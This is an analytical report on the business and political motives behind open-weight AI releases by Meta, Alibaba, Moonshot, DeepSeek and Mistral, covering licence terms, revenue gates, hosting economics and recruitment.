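Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would follow within a few weeks, but Meta took 66 days to release them. In the meantime it released a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.3. The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish its weights. On 12 October Meta launched its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) lists only the company's paid interface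 and its coding tool as ways to use them, with no option to download the weights.

Muse Spark Open followed three days later. It is almost certainly the promised version of Spark 1.2, since the image file in Meta's announcement has that number in its name. This time Meta wanted the model to be widely available. Seven outside platforms sold access from the first day, including OpenRouter, which Meta had turned down in July. Meta used its own licence instead of Apache 2.0. The licence is free for many developers but has some commercial terms.

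| Date | Model | Weights | Meta's best released model? | Did Meta sell access to models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 | Open | Yes | No |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open | Yes | No |
| Apr 2025 | Llama 4 | Open | Yes | No |
| Apr 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Yes | Private trial |
| Jul 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Yes | Yes |
| Aug 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | No | Yes |
| 12 Oct 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Yes | Yes |
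| 15 Oct 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | No | Yes |

Since Meta began preparing to sell access to its models, it has not published the weights of any model that was its best at the time. This is roughly what the release condition predicts. Once Wonder was on sale, the customers willing to pay most had a better model to buy, so Meta gave up little by publishing Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg makes a similar point in his essay, though about the American lead over other countries. He wrote that people always want the most advanced model, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable."

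The delay may have been unintentional, since extra safety training and preparing a model to run on many kinds of hardware both take time. But a company that cared most about giving people its best model could have published Spark 1.3 instead, or at least committed to publishing it.

### Conviction, catching up or politics?

There is decent evidence that Zuckerberg believes in openness. Programmers built Facebook on open-source software, and when he recruited LeCun in 2013, he assured him that the company already released its own. He overruled the doubters on Llama 2. He controls about 61% of Meta's votes, so he can act on a belief that investors do not share. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that the Llama releases were "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds. In April 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta would release open Muse models, and it later did.

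Zuckerberg's control of the company also counts against this reading, because no shareholder could have forced him to close Muse Spark. He seems to believe most consistently that many people should have access to powerful AI, which a free app can provide. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss (*Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*). Yet people who use Wonder depend on Meta's computers and rules, and Meta now lets people avoid that dependence only with its less capable models.

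Others think Meta opens its models when it is behind. This fits both Llama 2 and the August announcement. Ars Technica called that announcement another reboot of a struggling strategy, and Nolan suggested Meta was trying to regain momentum after several models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Investors were also worried about how much Meta was spending.

But two of the main decisions went against this pattern. Meta published Llama 3.1 even though the model was only 71 days behind the best closed model on the Progress Index, closer than most open-weight models have come. Meta kept Muse Spark closed even though the company itself described the model's family as a way to catch up. According to Axios, Meta knew that the new models might not compete in every area, and Quartz reports that coding was a relative weakness of Muse Spark. Meta's business had changed between the two releases.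 In 2024 it had no plans to charge for Llama, while Muse Spark was in trials with partners from the start. Whether Meta has a model to sell predicts its choices better than how far behind it is.

Meta's newest motive is political positioning. Releasing Llama 2 was a political risk, because the senators' letter about the LLaMA leak had come a month earlier. By 2026 Meta had more to gain from openness. Chinese companies led in open weights, and Zuckerberg could present Meta as the American alternative while asking Washington to relax the rules on training data and distillation. He made the same case in a *Wall Street Journal* article in July and in interviews around the time of the essay. Nolan concluded that Meta hoped openness would give it "a political argument for user and government support."

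The October announcement looks designed for that purpose. Its title calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which matters mainly to people who do not want a Chinese one. Some of them are ordinary customers with security rules to follow, so the label helps with marketing as well as politics. Wang also wanted an American option for developers in April, before the August campaign. Politics therefore probably affected the timing and presentation of Meta's return to open weights more than the decision to return.

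These motives are compatible, and no public document shows how Meta weighed them. The most plausible account is that Zuckerberg likes open models, that political advantage made him more eager to publish them in 2026, and that he is willing to release only those that Meta can give away with little harm to its business. If this is right, Meta will publish Spark 1.3 once its customers have moved on to something better. Publishing Wonder while it was still the best model Meta had to sell would be much stronger evidence of a commitment to openness.

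## How do Alibaba and Moonshot earn money from models anyone can download?

Meta could afford to give Llama away because it earned its money from advertising. Alibaba and Moonshot sell AI itself, so they need customers who will pay even though the weights are free. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, also owns China's largest AI cloud business, which rents out computers. Moonshot, a start-up founded in 2023, has no cloud business and earns its money mainly by selling access to its Kimi models.

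### What customers pay for

A developer can rent out the computers that run its model, or host the model and charge per token. It can also sell subscriptions to a product, such as a coding tool, or charge businesses for support. Most developers combine several of these. *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, the announcement of a free model from Zhipu (Z.ai), lists the download next to a paid interface and a coding subscription.

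Alibaba sells access to Qwen3.8-Max for $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. It also uses the model in Qoder, a coding tool, and QwenWork, an assistant for office work. Alibaba provides support mostly as part of the hosted service, which it recommends in Qwen's model card to users who want to avoid "infrastructure maintenance".

Customers pay Alibaba and Moonshot mainly because large models are expensive to run. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so running it requires at least a server full of AI chips. Suppose such a server rents for $30 an hour, an invented but plausible price. That is about $22,000 a month, whether or not anyone uses it. At Alibaba's prices, a company that sends 100 million tokens a month to a model of this size and gets 20 million back pays $320. It would have to send nearly 7 billion tokens a month before renting a server became cheaper,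 even without counting the engineers who look after it.

The paid model may also be better than the free one. The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max accepts only text and always reasons at length before it answers. The hosted version also accepts images, can answer without lengthy reasoning, has built-in tools and takes a million tokens by default, about four times as many as the downloadable version. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026), in the newsletter The Batch, called the difference disappointing.

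The blog Interconnected points out that some companies refuse to send sensitive data outside their own systems, least of all to a Chinese firm. Moonshot loses little when these companies download Kimi, because they would not have bought access anyway. It loses more when another hosting provider sells Kimi to customers who would otherwise have paid Moonshot.

### What Alibaba's accounts show

Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports revenue of 48.4 billion yuan ($7.1 billion) for its cloud and chip division, 45% more than a year earlier. AI-related products brought in 12.4 billion yuan of that, or 26%. In the September quarter, they brought in 17.9 billion yuan out of 61 billion, or 29%, according to *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026) in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报).

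These figures do not show how much customers paid for models, because "AI-related products" includes rented computing power and applications as well as paid access to models. Managers explained this on the August earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, expected annualized revenue from model and application services to pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year, according to Alibaba Cloud. Annualized revenue is the current rate of income projected over twelve months, so 10 billion yuan a year is 2.5 billion a quarter. If Alibaba only just met the June forecast, these services brought in about 5% of its cloud revenue that quarter and a fifth of its AI-related revenue. Most of the rest probably came from computing.

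Alibaba seems to earn far more from renting out computers than from selling models, as the complement argument requires. But that doesn't prove that free models bring in the rental customers. Alibaba's AI-related revenue has more than doubled year on year for thirteen quarters in a row, a period in which it released the weights of some flagship models and kept others closed. Demand for AI computing would have grown a great deal whatever Alibaba did with its weights.

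Customers can also run Qwen on another company's computers. Alibaba's filing cites an estimate that it has 38.1% of China's AI cloud market. The cloud firm in the invented example closed its best models because it kept only half of the customers. Qwen users may choose Alibaba more often than other cloud customers do, but Alibaba cannot count on getting most of them.

Alibaba also has good reason to want more income from the models themselves. The division that builds them lost 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter, more than four times its loss a year earlier. The cloud and chip division made an adjusted profit of 5.6 billion yuan, which was not enough to cover that loss. The model division also runs the Qwen consumer app and QwenWork, so models account for only part of what it lost.

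Selling models is attractive because margins are high and use is growing fast. Alibaba (2026) told investors in March that its model service was "a new engine driving cloud business growth". The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth* reports that customers were using six times as many tokens on its main model platform as three months earlier. If revenue triples in the second half of 2026, as Wu predicted, Alibaba will have much more to lose by giving away its best model (S in the release condition).

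### Which Qwen models Alibaba opened

Alibaba has never given everything away. A Qwen licence from 2024, archived in ScanCode LicenseDB, required companies to ask for permission if their product had more than 100 million monthly users. Licences became looser in 2025. After DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, many Chinese developers adopted that licence or the similar Apache 2.0 (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*). Alibaba used Apache 2.0 for its open Qwen models, but it kept its most capable line, Max, closed from its start in January 2025.

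Alibaba published a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights in February 2026, but the gap between its free and paid models then widened. The open models it released in April had 27 and 35 billion weights. It sold the larger Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a closed model, as it did Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.7-Plus. The Executive Brief's *Alibaba’s $0.40 Qwen moves closed, multimodal AI closer to every workflow* notes that Qwen3.7-Plus was cheaper than the previous model and did more, but customers could get it only from Alibaba.

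Wu had said in March that success with agents would depend on "very close integration of model with application". That would be a reason to keep a model inside the company's own products, but Wu was talking about strategy in general, so it is an inference that this is why the weights were closed.

Alibaba opened a Max model for the first time in August. It launched Qwen3.8-Max at the beginning of the month and published the weights on 12 August, which Brand and Lambert called "a rather surprising turn of events". According to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, the publicly stated aim was to reduce costs and remove barriers for developers. Qwen also mentions in its model card how widely people had adopted earlier models. Both reasons would have applied equally to the Max models that Alibaba had kept closed.

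Competition explains the timing better. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Zhipu took turns leading the open-weight field. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July and scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 47 for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days. It scored 58, slightly below a model anyone could download, so Alibaba could not have charged much more by keeping it closed. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) suggests that Alibaba also wanted to publish before governments tightened their rules, but offers no direct evidence.

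On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights*). Alibaba does not appear to have explained why. It promoted the model's lower running costs, coding ability and safety training, which included removing data that would have made it better at cyberattacks.

Qwen4-Max probably did not have a big enough lead over free models to explain why Alibaba kept it closed. Alibaba said it beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, but on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5 and Kimi scored 67.2. Alibaba also did not use the closure to raise prices. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than its predecessor.

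More likely, Alibaba wants people to use the model through its own services, where it earns the revenue Wu forecast and can sell them Qoder and QwenWork. This is an inference from what Alibaba sells and what it told investors. If it is right, the August release looks like an exception. Alibaba has released the weights of only one Max model in nearly two years. It did so just after a strong free rival appeared, and it attached conditions.

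### How Moonshot charges other hosts

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. According to Interconnected, it drew so little interest that the company decided to open later ones. The free models made Moonshot known abroad, especially among programmers looking for cheap coding help. Under the licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, even the largest companies only had to display the model's name in their products, as Willison (2026) notes. Any hosting provider could sell access to K2 without paying Moonshot.

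Moonshot could not shut those providers out, because it had too few computers to serve everyone itself. When K3 appeared, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a while. It sold K3 only on its own platform from 16 July, and published the weights 11 days later so that others could host the model. The release included a revenue gate, a clause that requires companies above a certain revenue to get a separate agreement first.

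The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository requires companies that sell access to language models to reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3, or any derivative model, commercially. This applies if the company and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, counting all revenue, not just sales of K3. Purely internal use is free. Building K3 into a product for end users is also free, unless the company also sells model access. Customers who get K3 from Moonshot or one of its certified partners don't need an agreement either.

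A hosting provider with $30 million in yearly revenue, $2 million of it from K3, would need an agreement even though its K3 sales are only a tenth of the threshold. The licence does not set a price, but press reports mention a share of up to 30% of a host's K3 revenue. At 30%, the provider would owe Moonshot $600,000 a year.

The fee would also change what hosts charge. Suppose every host, including Moonshot, spends 70 cents on computing to process a million tokens. If the weights are free for all, competition pushes the price down towards 70 cents and Moonshot earns almost nothing. A host that hands over a share s of its revenue and has costs of c must charge a price p such that

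p(1 − s) ≥ c

If c is 70 cents and s is 30%, another host must charge at least $1 to break even. At that price, Moonshot makes 30 cents whether it or the other host makes the sale. This suits Moonshot, which is short of computers, because it loses little when other hosts serve customers.

The gate therefore reduces both the sales Moonshot gives up (S) and the help it gives rivals (R). This partly explains why a start-up with few other products still publishes its flagships, which Habibi's theory did not predict. The protection is limited, because hosts below $20 million owe nothing and can undercut everyone else, and customers can switch to another free model if K3 becomes too expensive. However, Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it.

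### How the licences compare

Several other Chinese developers added conditions in 2026. The table shows what each licence would require of the same imaginary host if it earned $2 million from the licensed model.

| Model | Who needs permission | Threshold | The $30 million host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell model access | $20 million a year, whole group | Needs an agreement |
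| Qwen3.8-Max | Companies that sell model access or AI work assistants | $50 million a year, total revenue | Free |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | The same | None | Needs a licence |
| GLM-5.3 | Companies that sell model access | $10 billion a year, whole group | Free |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody | – | Free |
| MiniMax M3 | Anyone with a commercial product that uses it | $20 million a year from those products | Sends a notice and credits the model |

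Forkast and The Batch report the $50 million threshold for Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba removed the threshold for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of its next design. That model's licence, which a user posted on Qwen's download page, requires companies of any size that sell model access or an "AI Work Assistant" to get permission before any commercial use.

The definition of a work assistant covers independent products for coding and office work, with Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. It does not include translation tools or shopping assistants. Alibaba is willing to let other companies build on Qwen as long as they don't compete with the products it sells.

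MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, applies its licence terms to the widest range of businesses. Its M3 licence grants free use only for non-commercial purposes. Any business that earns money with the model must credit it publicly and notify MiniMax by email, and needs written authorization once the products that use it make more than $20 million a year. The licence also bans some uses, including military ones. MiniMax has also begun to sell permission through other companies. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* offers fixed monthly licences and custom ones for large customers, but lists no prices.

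Zhipu requires companies above $10 billion to pass a security review, rather than sign a commercial agreement, before they use GLM-5.3 commercially. Zhipu can "reasonably" decide the terms of the review. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence otherwise follows the MIT text almost word for word, and the review requirement doesn't affect any European company of normal size. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence, with no review.

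The review is an odd safety measure, since someone planning a cyberattack could avoid it by using a small host or downloading the weights. It may matter more as a way to make the biggest cloud companies negotiate, although Zhipu's licence does not require them to pay. Brand and Lambert also point out that the English text never defines "affiliates", so a company with large investors may not know whether the rule applies to it.

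Brand and Lambert wrote in September that Western companies were moving towards open licences, since Google and Meta had adopted Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese companies were making their licences stricter. The contrast weakened in October, when Meta attached its own commercial terms to Muse Spark Open.

Most of these companies license their smaller models more permissively. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0 two days after it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an exception. It is far smaller than Qwen3.8-Max but has a stricter licence. Perhaps Alibaba worried that rivals could host cheap models at a profit, or had decided to tighten its terms in general.

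### What the gates suggest about earlier free releases

Moonshot kept its first model closed, gave away the next ones while it was little known, and asked hosts to pay once K3 had made it famous. The free licences were probably a way to win users and attention. Interconnected largely agrees, and adds that the publicity helped Moonshot with investors.

But Moonshot may not have planned this from the beginning. K3 was very expensive to train, and the company expects to go public soon, so it needs revenue more than it did in 2025. Hosts had also become more of a threat. BestHub attributes the stricter licences partly to Chinese cloud companies selling cheap coding subscriptions built on other developers' open models. Alibaba was one of these companies, and it profited from free hosting rights before restricting them for its own models.

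Some earlier licences also had conditions. In 2023 and 2024, those for Llama 2 and some Qwen models restricted very large companies, so the unusually permissive period lasted little more than a year. The older limits were based on user numbers and affected only a handful of giants, whereas K3's restriction affects most serious hosts. Yet all the Chinese licences in the table except MiniMax's still let a business use the model internally for free. Alibaba and Moonshot evidently still want people to adopt their models, and mainly want to be paid when somebody else resells them.

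### Can a Chinese developer enforce these terms abroad?

The K3 licence names no governing law or court. If an American host ignored it, Moonshot would probably have to sue in the United States and begin by establishing which country's law applied. The host could argue that copyright does not protect weights because a training program rather than a person produced them. Moonshot would also have to find out that the host was using K3, which is difficult if the host has modified and renamed the model.

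In practice, the license terms apply mostly to companies that are easy to find. A large cloud provider advertises the models it offers, and its business customers want to know that it has the right to sell them. It will probably also want good relations with Moonshot for the next model. Interconnected reports that US companies are already signing agreements, which is evidence that the terms have some force. Mid-sized hosts that exceed $20 million but attract less attention are probably less likely to comply.

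The agreements create a new risk for Moonshot, because the US government can stop a contract with a Chinese company more easily than it can stop the use of downloaded weights. Officials in Washington have discussed ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models, but Peter Harrell, an export-control expert who served in the Biden administration, doubts that courts would let them ban the use of weights that a company has only downloaded. A download may count as a transfer of information, which the law partly exempts from such controls. To stop a contract, the Commerce Department can block certain technology deals with firms from countries it considers adversaries, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

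If that happened, American hosts above the threshold could no longer get the agreement the licence requires, so they would have to drop K3 or use it without permission. Smaller hosts, which need no contract, might be able to keep using it. Moonshot earned nothing from American hosts under K2's licence, but that licence required no contract that Washington could block.

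## Does openness help a developer recruit, as DeepSeek says?

DeepSeek has published all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone host them for free, whatever their revenue. Unlike Alibaba, it does not rent out computers to the people who use its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says DeepSeek is open partly because he thinks openness helps it attract researchers and keep them together. This benefit is T in the release condition.

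### Liang's argument in 2024

Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek's early research. In July 2024, six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, he gave an interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. DeepSeek had recently published V2, a model with a new design for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. The design cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount, and the interviewer asked whether rivals would quickly copy it.

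Liang replied that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI's closed models had not stopped others from catching up. He said the lasting asset was the team, because its members gain know-how and learn to innovate together. DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, he said, and researchers feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it also earned the company respect and made it more attractive.

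But when the interviewer asked how such a little-known company attracted the best people, Liang said they come for the hardest problems, and did not mention openness. DeepSeek also let researchers choose their own projects and use its computers without asking permission. Sun (2025), an academic who analysed the interview, adds that Liang pays extremely competitive salaries. People who joined DeepSeek got all of these things along with openness, so its success in hiring doesn't show how much openness contributed.

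### The leaked investor meeting

The fullest record of Liang's later views is a transcript of a four-hour online meeting with investors, which leaked in late July 2026. He held the meeting around the time of DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). According to Sinocism (2026), Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion.

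Neither Liang nor DeepSeek appears to have confirmed the transcript. The newsletter The Low Down published a translation with a warning that it came from an unofficial recording. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) annotates a version from Tencent's technology news site but does not confirm that the meeting happened.

Even so, the leaked transcript is probably genuine. Two months before the leak, TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had similarly told investors that open research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would come before making money. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that the state-owned outlet Yicai treated the transcript as a record of a real meeting. ChinaTalk's *The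 DeepSeek Thesis* mentions reports that the leak made Liang so furious that he paused a new funding round, which he would be unlikely to do over a forgery.

The exact wording is less reliable. In the version that Wu annotates, Liang describes "not open-sourcing" as a concession to others. Wu suspects a transcription error, and a fuller Chinese version has "open-sourcing", which makes more sense. In another passage, Liang seems to give three different figures for how far China is behind the United States (six months, eighteen months and two years).

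In the transcript, Liang presents openness as part of a vision without which he says he could not organize DeepSeek's staff. He says many of them cheered in the company's group chat when he cut a model's price to a quarter. He also says that customers get the same model whether they download it or use DeepSeek's own service: "We won't open-source an inferior model and then use a better one ourselves." By contrast, Alibaba's paid version of Qwen3.8-Max did more than the free one. Liang doesn't say whether his promise would also cover a model that only DeepSeek's researchers used.

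He also believes openness makes DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI. He argues that AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, and that a company that tried to keep all of that would provoke enough resistance to make it fail. A company that aims for 5% of the world's income will lose to one satisfied with 1%. DeepSeek therefore gives some of the value away, avoids fights over customers and concentrates on research.

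The part about cohesion is plausible, but the part about greed has little support so far. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed and charge much more than DeepSeek, yet they have stayed ahead of it.

### Why Liang does not fear other hosts

Liang says openness does not affect DeepSeek's revenue, because other companies cannot run its models cheaply enough to take its customers. He sets prices so that a new server pays for itself in ten months. He calls this a sixfold profit, presumably because a server lasts about five years, which is six times as long.

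Suppose that DeepSeek spends c on processing a million tokens and charges m times as much, while another host spends k times as much as DeepSeek. The other host can undercut DeepSeek and still make money only if

k < m

If DeepSeek spends 10 cents and charges 60 cents, m is 6. A host that spends 70 cents would lose money if it matched DeepSeek's price. If DeepSeek charged $10 instead, m would be 100, and a host with costs of $2 could easily undercut it. Liang uses similar multiples and admits that openness would hurt a company that wanted a hundredfold profit.

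DeepSeek's margins do seem to be about that high. ChinaTalk cites the company's own analysis from February 2025, which put R1's daily revenue at $562,027 and its profit at 545% of costs. That makes revenue nearly six and a half times costs, but DeepSeek counted free use as paid, so it earned less than that.

The argument depends just as much on what other hosts spend, and the only evidence for that is Liang's word. He thinks Alibaba's and Tencent's costs are several times DeepSeek's, because large companies struggle to organize the engineering work that makes a model cheap to run. But several times may still be less than six times. Liang also says that DeepSeek helps anyone who has trouble running its models, even competitors such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. If that help works well, it will lower their costs.

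Customers can also leave for reasons other than price. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026) reports that many companies run DeepSeek's models on their own computers instead of paying for its service. Some would never have sent their data to DeepSeek, but others probably would have paid. Moonshot, a similar start-up, thought other companies hosting its models were taking enough of its business to be worth charging. So openness probably costs DeepSeek some revenue, though not much as long as Liang is content with his present margins.

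### Do researchers choose open developers?

The best evidence about DeepSeek concerns keeping researchers rather than hiring them. In the transcript, Liang calls the team's stability his only core interest and the company's greatest risk. According to 虎嗅网, large companies had been trying to hire DeepSeek's main researchers since the second half of 2025, offering pay packages worth tens of millions of yuan and sometimes more than 100 million. DeepSeek had no well-developed share option scheme to compete with these offers, and outside funding was the way to create one.

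Liang told investors that the funding round had largely removed the risk of staff leaving, because they now held valuable options. This suggests that openness alone was not enough to keep his most sought-after researchers. He also says that fewer people leave DeepSeek than leave its competitors, and that most staff would stay for less money because they want to work on AGI. He gives no figures, and people who want to work on AGI do not necessarily care about publishing.

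Better evidence that researchers will accept lower pay in order to publish comes from biology. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers that each biologist received, and found that employers that let scientists publish offered about a quarter less pay. If AI researchers have the same preference, an open developer can hire somewhat more cheaply, or get better people for the same money. But a preference worth about a quarter of someone's pay would not matter much if a rival offered them several times their salary.

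Departures from other open developers suggest the same limit. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two of the researchers behind LLaMA, left Meta within months of the model's release to help found Mistral. Joelle Pineau, who had argued for a wide release of Llama 2, announced in April 2025 that she was leaving, while Meta still published the weights of its flagship models. Yann LeCun left later that year. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, left in March 2026, a few weeks after Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.5.

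These people left for various reasons, so their departures do not show that openness has no effect. LeCun wanted to pursue a different kind of AI. Lin left shortly before Alibaba began to withhold its larger models, and may have seen the change coming. Lample and Lacroix went on to publish weights at Mistral, so they may well have valued openness, but it did not keep them at Meta.

Openness may even make researchers harder to keep. A well-known open model makes its creators famous, which helps them raise money or get a better offer. Liang may have noticed this. According to ChinaTalk, he does not want individual researchers glorified, and he stresses that DeepSeek consists of ordinary people working as a team.

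Openness is not necessary for recruiting strong researchers. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, yet it has assembled a leading team. Meta hired many prominent researchers in 2025 by offering very high pay, even as it was becoming less open. Openness may still help a company that cannot match the leaders' pay or computing power, which describes DeepSeek in 2024 better than it describes Meta or DeepSeek now.

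Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly, for example by comparing how many candidates accept a company's offers before and after it publishes a model. The surge in research that Habibi found after LLaMA shows that people like to use open weights, but not that they want to work for the company that releases them.

Any recruiting advantage may also become less valuable. According to The Low Down, Liang told investors that the shortage of AI talent would soon pass, as shortages of web programmers and airline pilots had. If he is right, DeepSeek will need openness less to fill ordinary posts, though it will still have to keep the few people who know its methods best.

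### Papers and weights

In 2024, Liang treated publishing papers and publishing weights as one activity, but they offer researchers different things. The attention design in V2 began as a young researcher's idea, and a team spent months making it work. Other developers could copy the method from DeepSeek's paper, which also names the people who did the work. A researcher who wants the satisfaction of seeing others follow their ideas could get most of it at a company that published papers but kept its weights closed.

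Releasing weights along with a paper lets other researchers check the paper's claims, run their own experiments and build on the model. The work also reaches more people, because far more use a model than read a paper about it. An engineer who has spent a year making a model cheap to run may care more about those users than about citations. Liang's story about the price cut suggests that many of his staff feel this way, although a closed developer can also please its staff by lowering prices.

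Publishing papers and releasing weights also have different costs. A paper helps rivals build better models, while released weights let other hosts sell the developer's current one. A company worried mainly about lost sales could therefore publish its methods, keep the weights and lose only part of its appeal to researchers. T should count only the people who would not have joined or stayed for the papers alone, and there may be few of them. Stern's biologists valued the right to publish papers, so their choices are not evidence of how much anyone values released weights.

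### What outside shareholders change

Liang used to avoid outside money. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*, he feared investors might change DeepSeek's policy of free, open models. In the 2024 interview he said he had no plans to raise money in the short term, because the problem was getting chips rather than paying for them. By 2026 he wanted to buy as many chips as he could find at a reasonable price, and told investors he would be delighted to spend all the money from the funding round within six months.

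He then raised much more in a second round. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reports that the round brought in nearly twice its original target. 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*, reports that it raised 100 billion yuan, at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the new money. DeepSeek reportedly plans to apply for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026 and to go public in 2027.

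Investors still cannot force Liang to close the models. He controlled more than 80% of the company before the first round, according to 虎嗅网, and provided about 40% of that round himself. If he put nothing into the second round, these figures imply he still has over 60%, before counting the staff's options. Jiang (2026) also concludes in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the first round secured his control.

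But the new shareholders do change what DeepSeek has to achieve. Liang told investors that the company might earn several hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. If that means $500 million, the first round valued DeepSeek at about 100 times that revenue, so investors are counting on enormous growth. Other hosts' prices limit DeepSeek's margins, so it would have to grow by selling far more tokens. If it had a model good enough to charge much more for, publishing the weights would cost shareholders far more than it does now.

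The options could also weaken the talent motive. DeepSeek issued them to keep its researchers, but they also give those researchers a financial reason to want higher profits. Staff who once welcomed price cuts may like them less when the cuts lower the value of their shares.

Liang's public position has softened slightly. In 2024 he said, "We will not change to closed source." In the transcript he says that DeepSeek will publish models and that its strongest one "may also be open-sourced". The difference could come from casual speech or poor transcription, and DeepSeek's behaviour has not changed so far. 孔 found that from when news of the fundraising broke to late October 2026, the company's official account had posted only about models, open source and technical reports.

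## Why did Mistral, OpenAI and Nvidia release open weights?

Mistral, OpenAI and Nvidia have all published weights but run very different businesses, so comparing them helps show which motives for openness depend on what a company sells. Mistral began as a small company that needed attention. OpenAI sells access to closed models and already had hundreds of millions of users when it released gpt-oss. Nvidia sells the chips that run most of the world's models.

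### Mistral: attention first, then private installation

Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher. That September they released Mistral 7B by posting a bare download link on X. It had 7 billion weights and beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size on the benchmarks Mistral reported. In December they released Mixtral the same way, and it roughly matched GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT.

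Releasing open weights is cheap advertising for a new company. Interconnects notes that a developer can win many users with one good open model, without a marketing campaign or contracts with large companies, and that many AI companies have raised a lot of money on less. Within days of releasing Mixtral, Mistral announced €385 million of new funding at a valuation of about $2 billion. The releases probably helped, but the founders had already raised €105 million in June, before they had any model, so their reputations also attracted investors.

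Mistral began withholding the weights of some models almost immediately. In the same week that it released Mixtral, it opened a paid service. Customers could use the service's best model, Mistral Medium, but could not download it. The table shows Mistral's main releases.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sep 2023 | Mistral 7B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Dec 2023 | Mixtral | Open, Apache 2.0 |
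| Dec 2023 | Mistral Medium | Closed |
| Feb 2024 | Mistral Large | Closed |
| Jul 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Open for research, paid licence for commercial use |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed |
| Dec 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Dec 2025 | Devstral 2 (coding) | Open, with a revenue gate |
| Oct 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Announced, with weights to follow |

Until the middle of 2025, Mistral seems to have used small free models to advertise larger paid ones. It can also install a closed model on a customer's own computers under a private contract, which gives the customer one of the main benefits of open weights without Mistral having to publish them. The bank HSBC agreed in December 2025 to run Mistral's commercial models itself, and France's armed forces ministry signed an agreement to use Mistral's models on French infrastructure.

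These contracts weaken a common explanation for open weights, that customers demand them. A bank that wants to keep its data in its own building needs a copy of the model's weights, but it doesn't need them to be public.

Mistral also sells independence from American and Chinese suppliers. Private installation provides most of that independence too, since nobody abroad can switch the model off. Publishing the weights under a permissive licence also lets customers keep using and modifying the model without anyone's permission if Mistral goes bankrupt or a foreign company buys it. That matters to a government or a bank planning ten years ahead, but it probably doesn't explain the releases by itself.

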